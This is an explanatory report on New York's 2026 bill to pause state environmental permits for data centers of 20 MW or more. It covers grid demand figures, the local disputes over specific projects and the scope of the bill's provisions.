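# New York's 2026 bill to pause large data centers

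## What the legislature passed, and how New York approves and powers data centers

The *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) is a New York bill, numbered S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly, that both houses of the state's legislature approved on June 4, 2026. For one year, the bill would bar the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's environmental permits, from approving new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, unless construction had already begun. It would also add lasting rules on who pays for data centers' electricity and water, how much of their power must be renewable, what they owe the places that host them, and how they pay construction workers. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower pause by executive order, for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The bill had not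 yet reached her desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026), and she has until about the end of the year to sign or veto it.

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or site full of computers that store, process or send data. According to the New York law firm Cuddy & Feder (2026), data centers contain servers, storage systems, switches and routers, and support cloud computing, online payments, streaming and AI. Nearly all the electricity these machines use becomes heat, so data centers need cooling equipment, which often uses water. Most sites also keep diesel generators for power cuts.

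AI has made new data centers much larger. AI models run on graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, and companies train the biggest models on tens of thousands of these chips working together. The chips exchange data constantly, so they have to be close together. Each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws a kilowatt or more.

A New York home draws roughly one kilowatt on average. amNewYork's *Wave of Big Tech's AI data centers are coming for New York* cites an estimate by the state's grid operator that one megawatt (MW), or 1,000 kilowatts, can power about 1,000 homes for a year. The bill defines a data center as a computing site of at least 1 MW, and a large data center as one of at least 20 MW, the equivalent of about 20,000 homes. The governor's order starts at 50 MW, or about 50,000 homes. In a client alert on the order, Cuddy & Feder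 (2026) estimate that a data center of that size typically covers at least 150,000 square feet, more than two and a half football fields. Several developers now propose sites of 500 MW, each of which would use as much electricity as about half a million homes. These comparisons are for energy use over a whole year. On a hot afternoon, a home with its air conditioning on draws several times its average, so a megawatt can power far fewer homes.

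Demand across New York peaked at 31,405 MW in 2025, according to *Power Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market. A 500 MW data center would add 1.6 percent to that peak. But the grid has little spare capacity. NYISO's margin for summer 2026 is only 417 MW under expected conditions. Since 2019, power plants with 4,400 MW of capacity have shut down, while new and upgraded ones have added 2,900 MW.

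### Who decides what

A data center developer in New York needs approvals from several bodies, each of which reviews one part of the project.

New York leaves land use to its cities, towns and villages. In a town, the town board writes the zoning law, a planning board reviews site plans, and a zoning board of appeals grants exceptions. The town board can also pass a local moratorium. For large wind and solar farms, a state siting office can set aside local rules it finds too burdensome. No state office can do this for data centers, so a developer whose project is rejected locally has little recourse outside the courts.

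The State Environmental Quality Review Act requires a town or state agency to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. One agency, often the local planning board, leads the review on behalf of the others. If it concludes that the project may do significant harm, someone (usually the developer) must prepare an environmental impact statement before any agency can approve the project. Otherwise, the review ends. An agency can also write a generic environmental impact statement, which covers a whole type of project and which later reviews of individual projects can rely on. The July order depends on this kind of review.

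DEC's own permits cover a site's air emissions, water withdrawals and discharges. A large bank of diesel backup generators can require an air permit. A developer needs a water withdrawal permit for equipment able to take 100,000 gallons a day or more from a river, lake or well, and a discharge permit to release cooling water into a stream. Construction that disturbs an acre or more generally needs stormwater permit coverage. A data center that buys its water from a town and sends its wastewater to the town's sewers needs fewer of these approvals. The bill's freeze applies only to DEC, so its effect on a project depends on which DEC approvals the project needs.

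The Public Service Commission (PSC), staffed by the Department of Public Service, regulates utilities and their electricity rates. Under existing law, a utility cannot charge a rate until it has filed the rate and the PSC has approved it. The PSC does not choose where a data center goes, but it can influence how one connects to the grid and what the connection costs. In February 2026 it opened a proceeding on connections for very large customers. Two public bodies, the New York Power Authority and the Long Island Power Authority, set their own rates. The New York Power Authority is the connecting utility for 5,774 MW, close to half, of the demand now waiting to join the grid.

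A developer who wants to attach a load of more than 10 MW to the bulk transmission system, or more than 80 MW to local lines, must first enter NYISO's interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to connect. NYISO then studies whether the new load would harm the reliability of the high-voltage grid. Once a NYISO committee approves the study, the developer negotiates an agreement with the company that owns the local transmission lines, and the two settle which upgrades the project needs and who builds them. NYISO is not a party to the agreement and has no power to approve or reject the project.

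The *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), by NYISO's Market Monitoring Unit, an independent watchdog over the wholesale market, describes a gap in this division of labor. NYISO's study of a project does not create a binding requirement to upgrade the grid, or test whether the state will have enough power plants once many such projects are running. There is no formal process for warning state and local authorities when another large load would undermine reliability. A developer can also pass the study by describing a cryptocurrency mine that will switch off at peak demand, and perhaps later convert the site to a use that cannot switch off, without a new study. The unit recommends that NYISO calculate how much inflexible demand each part of the grid can take, and that utilities and the state use those limits to restrict connections or set conditions on them. A one-year halt to DEC permits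 would neither calculate nor apply such limits, but it would give the PSC time to do so.

### How much demand is waiting

Published figures for the size of the queue differ. The bill's sponsor gave one in a press release, New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The governor's order has another, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), and a New York Public Service Commission order (2026) in the February proceeding has a third.

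| Date of the figure | What it covers | Projects | Megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | All large loads | 6 | 1,045 | NYISO |
| July 2025 | All large loads | 29 | 6,055 | NYISO |
| February 2026 | All large loads | Not given | 11,900 | New York Public Service Commission |
| May 1, 2026 | All large loads | 51 | 12,670 | NYISO |
| May 2026 | Data center requests, as the order presents them | Not given | Nearly 12,000 | DLA Piper |
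| June 5, 2026 | "Large data centers" | 28 | 9,682 | New York State Senate |

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count. NYISO's total includes every large electricity user, and NYSRC (2026), a June report for the council that sets the state's grid reliability rules, lists all 51 by name. Two entries totaling 1,056 MW are for the chip factory that Micron plans near Syracuse. Others are a state health laboratory, a GE Vernova research site and what looks like a wastewater plant. Without these, the total falls to about 11,500 MW. The purpose of some remaining entries is unclear from their names, including "Infrastructure 1" and "Infrastructure 2" in St. Lawrence County, which have a combined request of 2,795 MW. Differences in how people classify such entries could easily explain the sponsor's lower figure. Another circulating count, of 24 proposals and about 9,000 MW, is probably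 an earlier tally of the same kind.

The "nearly 12 gigawatts" (a gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 MW) seems to have first referred to all large loads, not just data centers. In February the PSC used 11.9 GW for large loads of every kind, and noted that more than 8.3 GW of new load had entered the queue in 2025 alone. By July almost the same two numbers were being described as data center figures from May, and law firms' summaries such as Linklaters (2026) repeated them in that form. The 12 GW figure is acceptable as a rough estimate of data center requests, but it is probably somewhat too high.

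Eleven of the 51 requests on the list, totaling 4,974 MW, are in St. Lawrence County, a rural area on the Canadian border next to one of the Power Authority's large hydroelectric dams. The average request on the list is for 248 MW. Only seven are for less than 50 MW, totaling 207 MW, so raising the threshold from the bill's 20 MW to the order's 50 MW affects very little of the demand in the queue. The change may matter more outside the queue, because a data center of 20 to 80 MW on local lines doesn't have to enter it.

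Most of this demand will probably never appear. Requesting a connection costs little compared with building, and developers often file in several places before they choose a site. As of May 1, 33 of the 51 projects had yet to complete NYISO's impact study, and NYISO listed one as under construction. Five were still waiting after their planned start dates, including the North Country Data Center, which applied in January 2020 and planned to open in December 2024. NYISO's forecasters expect at most about 2,880 MW of the queued demand, including chip factories, to be on the grid by 2040, less than a quarter of what developers have requested. Their forecast has not grown with the queue, which has doubled since July 2025, when they expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW by 2035.

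Even so, 2,880 MW would be a large change for New York. Only about 500 MW of large loads have started up in the state over the past decade, most of them cryptocurrency mines, according to NYISO's Market Monitoring Unit. Developers of most of the loads in the queue have said that they do not plan to generate their own power or cut back when demand peaks, so the grid would have to supply their full demand at those times. New York's data center industry is small compared with those of Texas and northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. The bill would have DEC count the state's existing data centers and record their size, location and power use.

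### From passage to law

After both houses pass a bill, the legislature normally waits to deliver it until the governor's office asks for it. Hochul's office requests bills in batches and has often left the larger or more controversial ones until late in the year, as Hughes (2026) explains in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. The legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026, and Hochul signed more than 175 of them between the end of the session in June and early September. The year before, a bill on medical aid in dying waited until mid-December. Six months without a decision is therefore ordinary for a bill like this one and is weak evidence of what she will do.

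If a bill is delivered to the governor while the legislature is in session, the state constitution gives her ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it, and the bill becomes law if she does nothing. After the legislature's final adjournment she has thirty days, and a bill still unsigned at the end of that period does not become law, as Rudin and Shparber (2026) point out in *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature*. It is not always obvious which deadline applies, because the two houses usually stop regular work in June but don't formally adjourn until around the end of the year. The governor can have until January to act on a bill delivered in the last days of December.

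The legislature can override a governor's veto with two-thirds of each house, or 42 of the 63 senators and 100 of the 150 Assembly members. The June votes narrowly cleared both thresholds. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports votes of 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, while TechInformed reports 43 to 17 in the Senate. Overrides are still rare in Albany, and members who voted for a bill do not always vote to override a governor of their own party.

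More often, the governor's lawyers and the legislative leaders agree on changes, she signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature enacts the changes early in the next session, which begins in January. New York calls this a chapter amendment, because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. It can raise a threshold, move a date or remove a section, so the text that passed in June may differ from the rules that data center developers face. The bill as it stands takes effect as soon as she signs it. If she signs it in late December 2026, it would hold up DEC's approvals until late December 2027.

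## How local opposition led to the June 2026 vote

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat, introduced the bill late on Monday, June 1, and both houses passed it that Thursday. Little in it was new, since Gonzalez had been trying to regulate data centers' energy use since December 2024 and a bill to halt permits had been in committee since February. Meanwhile, residents of several upstate towns were fighting individual projects. Some found that their local officials favored the data center, and others learned that a town could do little more than delay it. By spring, some were asking the state to step in.

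### The STAMP industrial park

The longest-running dispute is in the town of Alabama, in rural Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester. The Genesee County Economic Development Center is building the Western New York Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) there, an industrial park of about 1,250 acres. The center is the county's industrial development agency, a public body that grants tax breaks to attract employers and collects fees from the companies it helps. The park's western edge borders the territory of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation.

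Stream Data Centers, a Texas company, first proposed a $6.3 billion data center at STAMP, and the agency approved nearly $472 million in subsidies for it. The Nation and the Sierra Club sued on July 1, 2025. According to Rochester Beacon's *STAMP project faces new legal challenge* (2025), they claimed the agency had violated the State Environmental Quality Review Act, in part by ending its review without details of the project. The park's generic environmental impact statement dated from January 2012, when the county was planning for factories. Stream then canceled the project, which made the lawsuit moot. Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025) describes the cancellation as a victory for the Nation, although Stream vowed to return.

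By December 2025, Stream had proposed a new 500 MW data center. Opponents described it as more than twice the size of the old project in a press release, which Orleans Hub published as *Allies of Tonawanda Seneca Nation strongly oppose ‘monstrous data center’* (2025). Stream wants to build three buildings, each more than 100 feet tall, totaling 2.2 million square feet. The Rural Blog (2026), summarizing New York Times reporting, gives the cost as $19.4 billion.

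Members of the Nation hunt and gather medicinal plants in an old-growth forest near the site. They fear that constant light and noise would harm the forest, and that stormwater from Stream's land would damage a creek that runs through their territory. Other residents worry about their electricity bills and the nearby Iroquois National Wildlife Refuge.

Many also object to the tax breaks. In *Update on STAMP Data Center*, written for the Sierra Club, Ciurczak (2026) calculated that the $801 million Stream was requesting in February came to $6.4 million for each of the 125 permanent jobs it expected to create. NY Renews, a coalition of nearly 400 environmental, labor and community groups, later put the request at $1.46 billion, or about $11.7 million per job. In return, Stream would pay the county, the town and the school district $285 million over 30 years, according to Orleans Hub's *Stream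 Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County*.

The development agency's conflict of interest drew as much criticism as the building plans. The agency led the environmental review of a project in its own park, so it decided how serious the project's harms were. It could also earn between $76 million and $126 million in fees if its board approved the project, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Today’s open house about data center at STAMP will be rescheduled* that the Nation and the legislature of neighboring Orleans County asked for DEC to lead the review instead. State officials also raised concerns about the conflict, but the agency kept the role. The conflict gave critics grounds to object to the review without showing that it was careless.

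The town's planning board, which had a separate decision to make, took comments in May 2026. Its published file includes a letter from the Sierra Club and another from two city councilmembers supporting the Nation (Town of Alabama Planning Board, 2026). The board's draft findings, dated May 27, describe a 400-foot buffer around the site (Town of Alabama Planning Board, 2026). The board was therefore still working on the project when the legislature voted eight days later.

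Stream is still pursuing the project. In July, Ashley (2026) reported in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* that Plug Power, a hydrogen company with land in the park, would go ahead with a $142 million sale to Stream, with a final closing deadline in March. The governor's order now holds up any DEC permits the project needs. In *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land*, the Global Justice Ecology Project (2026) was still asking supporters on November 11 to write to Hochul and demand that she stop the project permanently.

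### Lansing

In August 2025 TeraWulf, a company that began as a bitcoin miner, proposed an AI data center on the site of a closed coal-fired power plant in Lansing, a town of 11,000 people on Cayuga Lake. TeraWulf has an 80-year lease on 183 acres there. It has the right to develop up to 400 MW, according to a securities filing cited in Inside Climate News' *A Data Center Could Be Coming to an Upstate New York Town*. But the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a public policy institute at the State University of New York, lists the project at 300 MW in a table based on NYISO's queue. Residents worried about electricity costs, noise and water, and environmental groups worried about damage to the lake.

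The town board was already rewriting its zoning code when it held a hearing in September on a one-year moratorium on most large developments, which would have given it time to finish. Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium amid controversy over proposed AI data center* describes how people on both sides mostly treated the proposal as a decision about TeraWulf, though it covered more than data centers. The president of the local building trades council told the board that a moratorium would hurt workers and the town's economic future. TeraWulf's lawyers called for town officials to resign, and the company accused board members of not being open about the proposal. The town supervisor, Ruth Groff, defended the board's conduct.

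The moratorium also prompted an unsuccessful write-in campaign for two town board seats in the November 4 election, according to E&E News' *Finger Lakes data center proposal sparks political uproar*. On November 19 the board withdrew the moratorium anyway, without discussion or explanation, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Lansing Board Withdraws Ordinance That Would Have Stalled TeraWulf Data Center* (2025).

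TeraWulf still could not build, because the town had interpreted its zoning code as barring a data center from the site. The company appealed, and in December the zoning board of appeals ruled 3 to 2 that a data center is a form of "general processing", which the code permits in that district. The board rejected two of the company's other arguments, and most speakers at the hearing opposed the project, according to *TeraWulf data center clears zoning hurdle in Lansing* (2025).

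Because of that phrase, TeraWulf did not have to seek a use variance. In New York, an owner seeking one must prove, among other things, that no permitted use would bring a reasonable return, and few can. A permitted use needs only site plan review, in which a planning board can set conditions on layout, noise and lighting but has much less discretion to reject a project.

Two local groups, FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now, sued in January 2026 to overturn the ruling through an Article 78 petition, the standard way to challenge a public body's decision in New York. A judge has since affirmed their right to bring the case, 607NewsNow reported. TeraWulf presented its site plan to the planning board on April 27. If the groups win, the company will probably have to ask for the variance after all. The Rockefeller Institute lists the project among those that the governor's order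 could delay.

### Lysander and Tonawanda

A moratorium passed much more easily in Lysander, a town northwest of Syracuse. In May 2025 Ranalli Super DC applied to NYISO to connect a 300 MW data center on 124 acres of industrial land. By April 18, 2026, more than 1,600 people had signed a petition against it, according to CNY Signal. Water is one of opponents' main worries. One speaker told the council in nearby Auburn that the data center could use several times as much water each day as the whole city, although its use would depend mostly on how Ranalli cooled it.

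Lysander's town board adopted a data center moratorium three weeks after ordering a draft, and no board member voted no at any stage. The board told its attorney to draft the moratorium on April 16 and sent the draft to the planning board on April 24. The planning board endorsed it 5 to 0 three days later, according to the Town of Lysander's *Data Center Moratorium Updates* (2026). More than 350 residents came to the May 7 meeting, where the town board unanimously adopted a six-month pause.

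The town's six-month moratorium left little time to plan for a project of this size. The town set up an advisory committee, which was meeting in July, and Onondaga County committed $500,000 to study whether hyperscale data centers are feasible there. The moratorium was due to expire in early November unless the town extended it. The governor's order still blocks the project for now, according to Central Current's *New York paused AI data center development for a year*.

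Riverview Innovation & Technology Campus wants to build a $2 billion, 300 MW data center on the site of the former Tonawanda Coke plant in the Town of Tonawanda, outside Buffalo. On June 3, the day before the legislature voted, hundreds of residents came to a meeting about the plan, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). They spoke about pollution, noise, property values and electricity bills, and one compared the plan to Love Canal, the Niagara Falls neighborhood built beside a buried chemical dump. Some asked for a state moratorium, and Bill Conrad, who represents the area in the Assembly, responded that he would cosponsor one. His response is direct evidence that a local fight moved a legislator, but the Assembly's speaker had already announced the day before that the bill would pass. The developer says it still plans to build and is waiting for a backlog at NYISO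 to clear.

### Local moratoriums before the vote

At least four municipalities had adopted moratoriums by the end of May 2026, and three of these were in force.

| Municipality | County | Adopted | Length | Status at the end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town of Dryden | Tompkins | July 2024 | 18 months | Replaced by permanent zoning in February 2026 |
| City of North Tonawanda | Niagara | July 2024 | Two years | In force |
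| Town of Lysander | Onondaga | May 7, 2026 | Six months | In force |
| Town of Oneonta | Otsego | May 2026 | One year | In force |

Most of these towns were responding to a particular developer's plans. Dryden acted after a company proposed a data center there, and Oneonta acted after another company, Eco-Yotta, asked it to rezone about 150 acres of farmland. North Tonawanda extended its moratorium for a year in June 2026, while the developer Digi Power X was planning to convert a cryptocurrency mine into a data center.

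The count could be slightly higher. The town of Lewiston, in Niagara County, scheduled a hearing on a moratorium for April 13 and may have passed one afterwards. The Rockefeller Institute dates a one-year moratorium in Perth, in Fulton County, to June 4, 2025, but probably meant June 4, 2026, the day of the vote in Albany. *New York Moratoria* (2026), an inventory compiled in April, does not list Perth. It also lists no moratorium in force anywhere in the state, because it omits North Tonawanda's.

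No county seems to have passed a data center moratorium. St. Lawrence County came close on June 1, but its legislators instead passed a resolution that affirmed local control and urged towns to consider their own moratoriums. But in September the town board of Massena, in the same county, voted 3 to 2 to clear the way for a 635 MW data center near the St. Lawrence River, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026).

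Most of New York's local moratoriums came after the legislature's vote. By late July the Rockefeller Institute counted 17 municipalities with a moratorium or a permanent restriction. In August the law firm Cuddy & Feder, in *Data Centers in New York*, counted at least 20 with an active moratorium. East Greenbush and Brookhaven passed theirs within two days of the governor's order. By then, towns may well have been following the state's example, or protecting themselves in case its pause proved too short. Few local moratoriums had passed before the June vote, so a wave of them cannot explain it. The local opposition legislators had seen by that point was mostly petitions, crowded meetings and lawsuits.

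Local moratoriums are also open to legal challenge. Courts expect a moratorium to last for a reasonable and definite time, serve a valid public purpose, address a burden on the public at large and follow the proper procedure. Cuddy & Feder argue that many towns fail this test because they use moratoriums to keep data centers out and never do the planning that is supposed to justify the delay. Dryden, by contrast, used its 18-month moratorium to rewrite its zoning code, which now prohibits data centers. A state moratorium would not depend on each town's planning or ability to pay for a legal defense.

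### The statewide campaign

The groups that took up the cause in Albany wanted somewhat different things. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, was the most opposed to data centers in themselves, as the title of its *6 Reasons Why New York Must Say “NO” to Data Centers* (2026) suggests. Gonzalez named the group as a partner when the bill passed.

Food & Water Watch's main argument was about electricity prices. Its April fact sheet, *New York’s Data Center Crisis* (2026), reports that residential rates in New York rose 44 percent between 2020 and 2025, against 32 percent nationally. Little of that rise can have come from AI data centers, since few large ones had opened in the state by then, but it helps explain why people worried about another increase. The fact sheet also says that the 9,000 MW data centers were seeking is about 1.5 times what the state's households consume.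 This is roughly right if every project gets built and runs at full power all year, which is very unlikely. The group's web article made the same comparison with the power that "all New Yorkers" consumed. If that includes businesses, the figure is about three times too high, because 9,000 MW running constantly would use only about half as much electricity as the whole state.

The Alliance for a Green Economy, a New York group that works on energy costs and climate policy, cared at least as much about the permanent rules as about the pause. In the group's *New York Lawmakers Pass Sweeping Data Center Moratorium*, its director, Jessica Azulay, argued that demand was growing faster than the state could plan for and that data centers should pay the costs they create. The group also welcomed the bill's renewable energy requirements and payments to host communities.

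Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, focused on household bills and fossil fuels. Its *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* claims that one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills, and warns that customers could end up paying for gas plants built to serve data centers that never open. The New York Public Interest Research Group, or NYPIRG (2026), wanted a pause so that the state could assess the effects and give the public a say, which it called the minimum New Yorkers deserve. NY Renews (2026) described a moratorium as a common-sense step while the state works out how to regulate data centers, and stressed the effect on rural and Indigenous communities. The coalition also campaigned against the STAMP project, which tied the statewide effort to a local one.

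Supporters rallied at the Capitol on May 13, and the bill eventually collected more than 60 memos of support. Advocates had asked for a three-year pause but got a one-year pause. In their statements on the vote, four advocacy groups did not complain about the shorter pause and asked Governor Hochul to sign the bill.

### What the polls showed

The polls from before the vote were national. In early March 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten people opposed building AI data centers in their area, 48 percent of them strongly opposed as a share of all respondents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute gives Gallup's figure as 71 percent, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant in their community. NY Renews cited an Embold Research poll in which at least seven in ten Americans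 said they would oppose a data center near their home.

These results are consistent with the turnout at meetings in Lysander and Tonawanda, but they are weaker evidence of support for the bill, because someone can oppose a data center nearby and still want the state to have more of them. Neither question mentioned a moratorium, electricity rates or jobs, so support for a statewide pause could be higher or lower than opposition to a local project. The Siena Research Institute did not ask New Yorkers about a one-year moratorium until June 17 to 23, the Rockland County Business Journal reported. Legislators seem to have voted without a public poll of their own state on the question.

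### From disclosure rules to a moratorium

The oldest part of the bill began as the New York State Sustainable Data Centers Act, which Gonzalez introduced as S9960 in December 2024, at the end of the previous legislative session, and again in March 2025. The amended version, *Senate Bill S6394A* (New York State Senate, 2025), would have required data centers to publish annual reports on their energy use, banned incentives in fossil fuel power contracts between utilities and data centers, and required the PSC to set up a system of surcharges and discounts. Data centers would also have had to get 33 percent of their energy from renewable sources by 2030, 67 percent by 2035 and all of it by 2040, according to Scott's Rockefeller Institute brief, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026).

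That bill did not include a pause. The Senate's energy committee approved it, but it then went to the environmental conservation committee and stayed there.

Opinion among Democrats hardened as the queue grew. Assemblymember Jen Lunsford responded to the idea of public incentives for data centers with "Over my dead body", according to E&E News' *New York data center surge presents economic development conundrum*. Lunsford argued that the only economic benefit comes from building them. On February 6, 2026, Gonzalez and Liz Krueger, a Manhattan Democrat, introduced S9144, a moratorium on permits for new data centers. Three days later, Anna Kelles introduced the Assembly version, A10141, with eleven other Democrats. Kelles represents Tompkins County, which includes both Lansing and Dryden. Gonzalez and Krueger represent parts of New York City, where the main concerns are electricity bills and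 climate policy rather than nearby data centers.

According to BillTrack50's *NY A10141* (2026), the freeze would have applied to data centers able to use 20 MW or more and lasted until two agencies finished their work. DEC would have had to study the environmental effects and then issue regulations to reduce them. The PSC would have had to report on how data centers affect electricity and gas rates, and would have had three years to issue orders protecting other customers. The freeze would have continued if either agency had run late, although people usually called it a three-year moratorium.

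A10141 never left committee. The combined bill, S10642 and A11560, passed instead, though some accounts, including the Rockefeller Institute's in June, incorrectly list A10141 and S9144 as the legislation that passed.

### Three years become one

The New York State Senate's June 2, 2026, press release, *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill*, lists six earlier bills that went into the omnibus bill.

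| Earlier bill | Senate sponsor | Name or subject |
|---|---|---|
| S6394A | Gonzalez | Sustainable Data Centers Act |
| S8540 | Gonzalez | Accountability of Costs for Data Centers Act |
| S10546 | Gonzalez | Homegrown Energy Act |
| S9144A | Krueger and Gonzalez | Moratorium |
| S10847 | Comrie | Water use |
| S8546 | May | Grid modernization |

Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, sponsored the combined bill in that house. Some of its provisions were weaker than in earlier versions. Data centers would have to get 90 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2040, instead of 100 percent, and the freeze would last one year.

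Carl Heastie, the speaker of the Assembly, described the bill, which called for a one-year pause, as a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years. He told reporters that the two houses had consulted many other stakeholders, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Heastie did not say who had asked for what, but business groups were lobbying against any moratorium, and Hochul, who would have to sign the bill, had not endorsed one. In late May she said that data centers should cover their own energy costs without raising other people's bills, and that land use was a matter for local governments. A one-year pause was a smaller thing to ask of her. The labor standards in the bill may have been meant to win over construction unions, since the building trades had fought the moratorium in Lansing.

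The shorter freeze also no longer guarantees that new rules come before new permits. The February bill would have barred DEC from approving large data centers until the rules were in place. Under the bill that passed, the freeze ends after a year regardless of the agencies' progress. DEC has 18 months to finish its environmental study, so permits could resume six months before the study is due. The Alliance for a Green Economy describes the moratorium as a way to allow time for studies, but a year may not be long enough.

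The legislature's leaders had little time left. The state constitution requires a bill to be on members' desks in its final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor waives the wait. A bill introduced late on Monday could reach a vote on Thursday, the last scheduled day of the regular session. Any amendment would have restarted the wait, which is one reason such bills often need a chapter amendment later.

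By Tuesday, Heastie had told reporters that the Assembly intended to pass the bill and that lawmakers had been talking to Hochul's office about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026). Democrats acknowledged that they needed to respond to voters' concerns before the November election. Gonzalez denied that the election was the only motive and said the issue was bigger than any one election.

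### The arguments and the vote

Gonzalez argued that the state needed time to plan its energy supply before committing to so much new demand, and that technology companies had been writing their own rules. In her statement on the bill's passage, she said data centers accounted for 4 percent of the country's energy demand and claimed that this share was on track to triple within three years. Scott reports estimates that data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, rather than of all its energy, in 2023 and will use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Tripling would be close to the top of that range.

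Opponents of the bill argued that the state already had enough control. The Digital Power Network, a coalition of bitcoin miners and digital infrastructure companies, pointed out that a project of this size has to go through many reviews before construction, and warned that investors would take a moratorium as a sign that New York was not open for business. Others predicted lost jobs and less regulatory certainty. Large projects do go through many reviews, but each review covers only one project, and in Genesee County a body that stood to earn fees from the project led the main one. Both facts help explain why opponents of individual projects did not trust the existing process, though neither shows that the state should stop all large data centers for a year.

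The Senate passed the bill with votes from both parties, by either 44 to 16 or 43 to 17. Democrats won 41 of the 63 Senate seats in the 2024 elections, so at least two Republican senators must have voted for the bill, or at least three if the higher count is correct. The Assembly passed it 102 to 39. Democrats won 103 seats there, so all 102 votes could have come from Democrats, but NYPIRG, which supported the bill, described the vote in both houses as bipartisan.

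## The one-year freeze on state permits

The freeze takes up nine lines of the eleven-page bill. Two exemptions and the bill's definition of a large data center mostly determine which projects the freeze would stop.

### Which data centers count

In the text published by the New York State Senate, a site must meet two tests to count as a data center. It must take electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, have asked for such service, or have already caused a utility or municipality an expense. It must also have a peak demand of at least 1 MW for computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting, streaming support or related services, which the PSC can define. Facilities on the same site under common ownership or control count together, so a developer could not avoid a threshold by splitting a campus into small buildings. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes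 Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* notes that the definition could cover projects at an early stage, because a request for service is enough.

Sites that a public research institution controls and uses for research do not count. The bill does not define "public research institution", and a private university would probably not qualify.

Cuddy & Feder point out that a large data center, with peak demand of 20 MW or more, can be a mid-sized site serving any kind of industry, while the biggest AI data centers typically need 100 MW or more. Gonzalez acknowledged in a June 2 press release, published by the New York State Senate, that most data centers do not strain the grid as hyperscale ones do. Still, one reason for a low threshold is that a data center of 20 to 80 MW on local lines can connect without a NYISO study, so DEC may be the only state body that has to approve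 the individual project.

Only power used for computing and related services counts toward the 1 MW threshold, but the 20 MW definition does not repeat that condition. On a literal reading, a factory with a 2 MW computer room and a total demand of 40 MW could be a large data center. The Business Council of New York State complains in its memo opposing the bill, *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, that the definition would catch big computer-based projects that do not function as data centers. A court would probably read the thresholds together, especially as the bill excludes manufacturing from "computing infrastructure". A short chapter amendment could settle the point.

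### What the freeze would stop

For a year, DEC could not issue any permit, certificate, registration, license or other form of approval to a large data center. DEC uses registrations for smaller sources of air pollution, so even a modest bank of diesel generators could bring a project under the freeze. Most large projects on open land also need coverage under DEC's general stormwater permit, and "other form of approval" probably includes the letters DEC sends to builders who ask for that coverage. If those letters don't count, a site that uses town water and sewers might need very little from DEC, and the freeze would barely affect it.

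The freeze would apply only to DEC, although the Business Council of New York State describes the bill as a moratorium on "any state approval". A developer could still buy land, ask a town to rezone it, apply for tax breaks and wait in NYISO's queue. Lansing's planning board could keep reviewing TeraWulf's site plan. The broader moratorium bill that Gonzalez and Krueger introduced in February would have stopped all state and local permits until at least 90 days after DEC and the PSC had acted (DLA Piper, 2026).

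DEC could also keep working on applications during the freeze and have decisions ready for the day it ends, since the bill only stops it from issuing approvals. But the bill separately requires the developer of a large data center to hold a public hearing in a host community at least three months before DEC issues an approval, and to give residents 30 days' notice. This rule has no end date. A developer who wanted a permit on the first possible day would have to announce the hearing about four months earlier and follow requirements that DEC and the PSC have yet to write. If the agencies were slow to write them, the first approvals could come well after the year was over.

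The one-year freeze would begin the day Hochul signed the bill, because its last section makes it take effect immediately. Each month she has waited since June has delayed both the start and the end of the freeze by a month.

### The two exemptions

DEC could still modify, renew, reissue or recertify any approval it had already issued. Without this exemption, a data center whose permit expired during the year might have to shut down. But the exemption covers any earlier permit, not just those issued to data centers, and it sets no limit on the size of a modification. A developer who bought a closed factory or power plant might try to modify its old air and water permits instead of applying for new ones. DEC can partly guard against this by treating a request for a material change as a new application.

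The freeze also does not apply to "large data centers commencing construction on or before the effective date". The bill does not define this phrase, which could mean clearing trees, grading the land or pouring a foundation. Under federal air pollution rules, an owner who holds the necessary permits can commence construction just by signing contracts that would be costly to cancel. New York's courts are stricter when a town changes its zoning, and generally protect an owner only if the owner has a valid permit, has done substantial work and spent substantial money. DEC would have to choose a test, and until it did, developers would have a reason to start some work before the governor signed.

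If a developer had started only the first building of a phased project by the effective date, it is unclear whether the later buildings would also be exempt. The Lansing data center, for example, would start at 138 MW and could grow to 400 MW, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects*.

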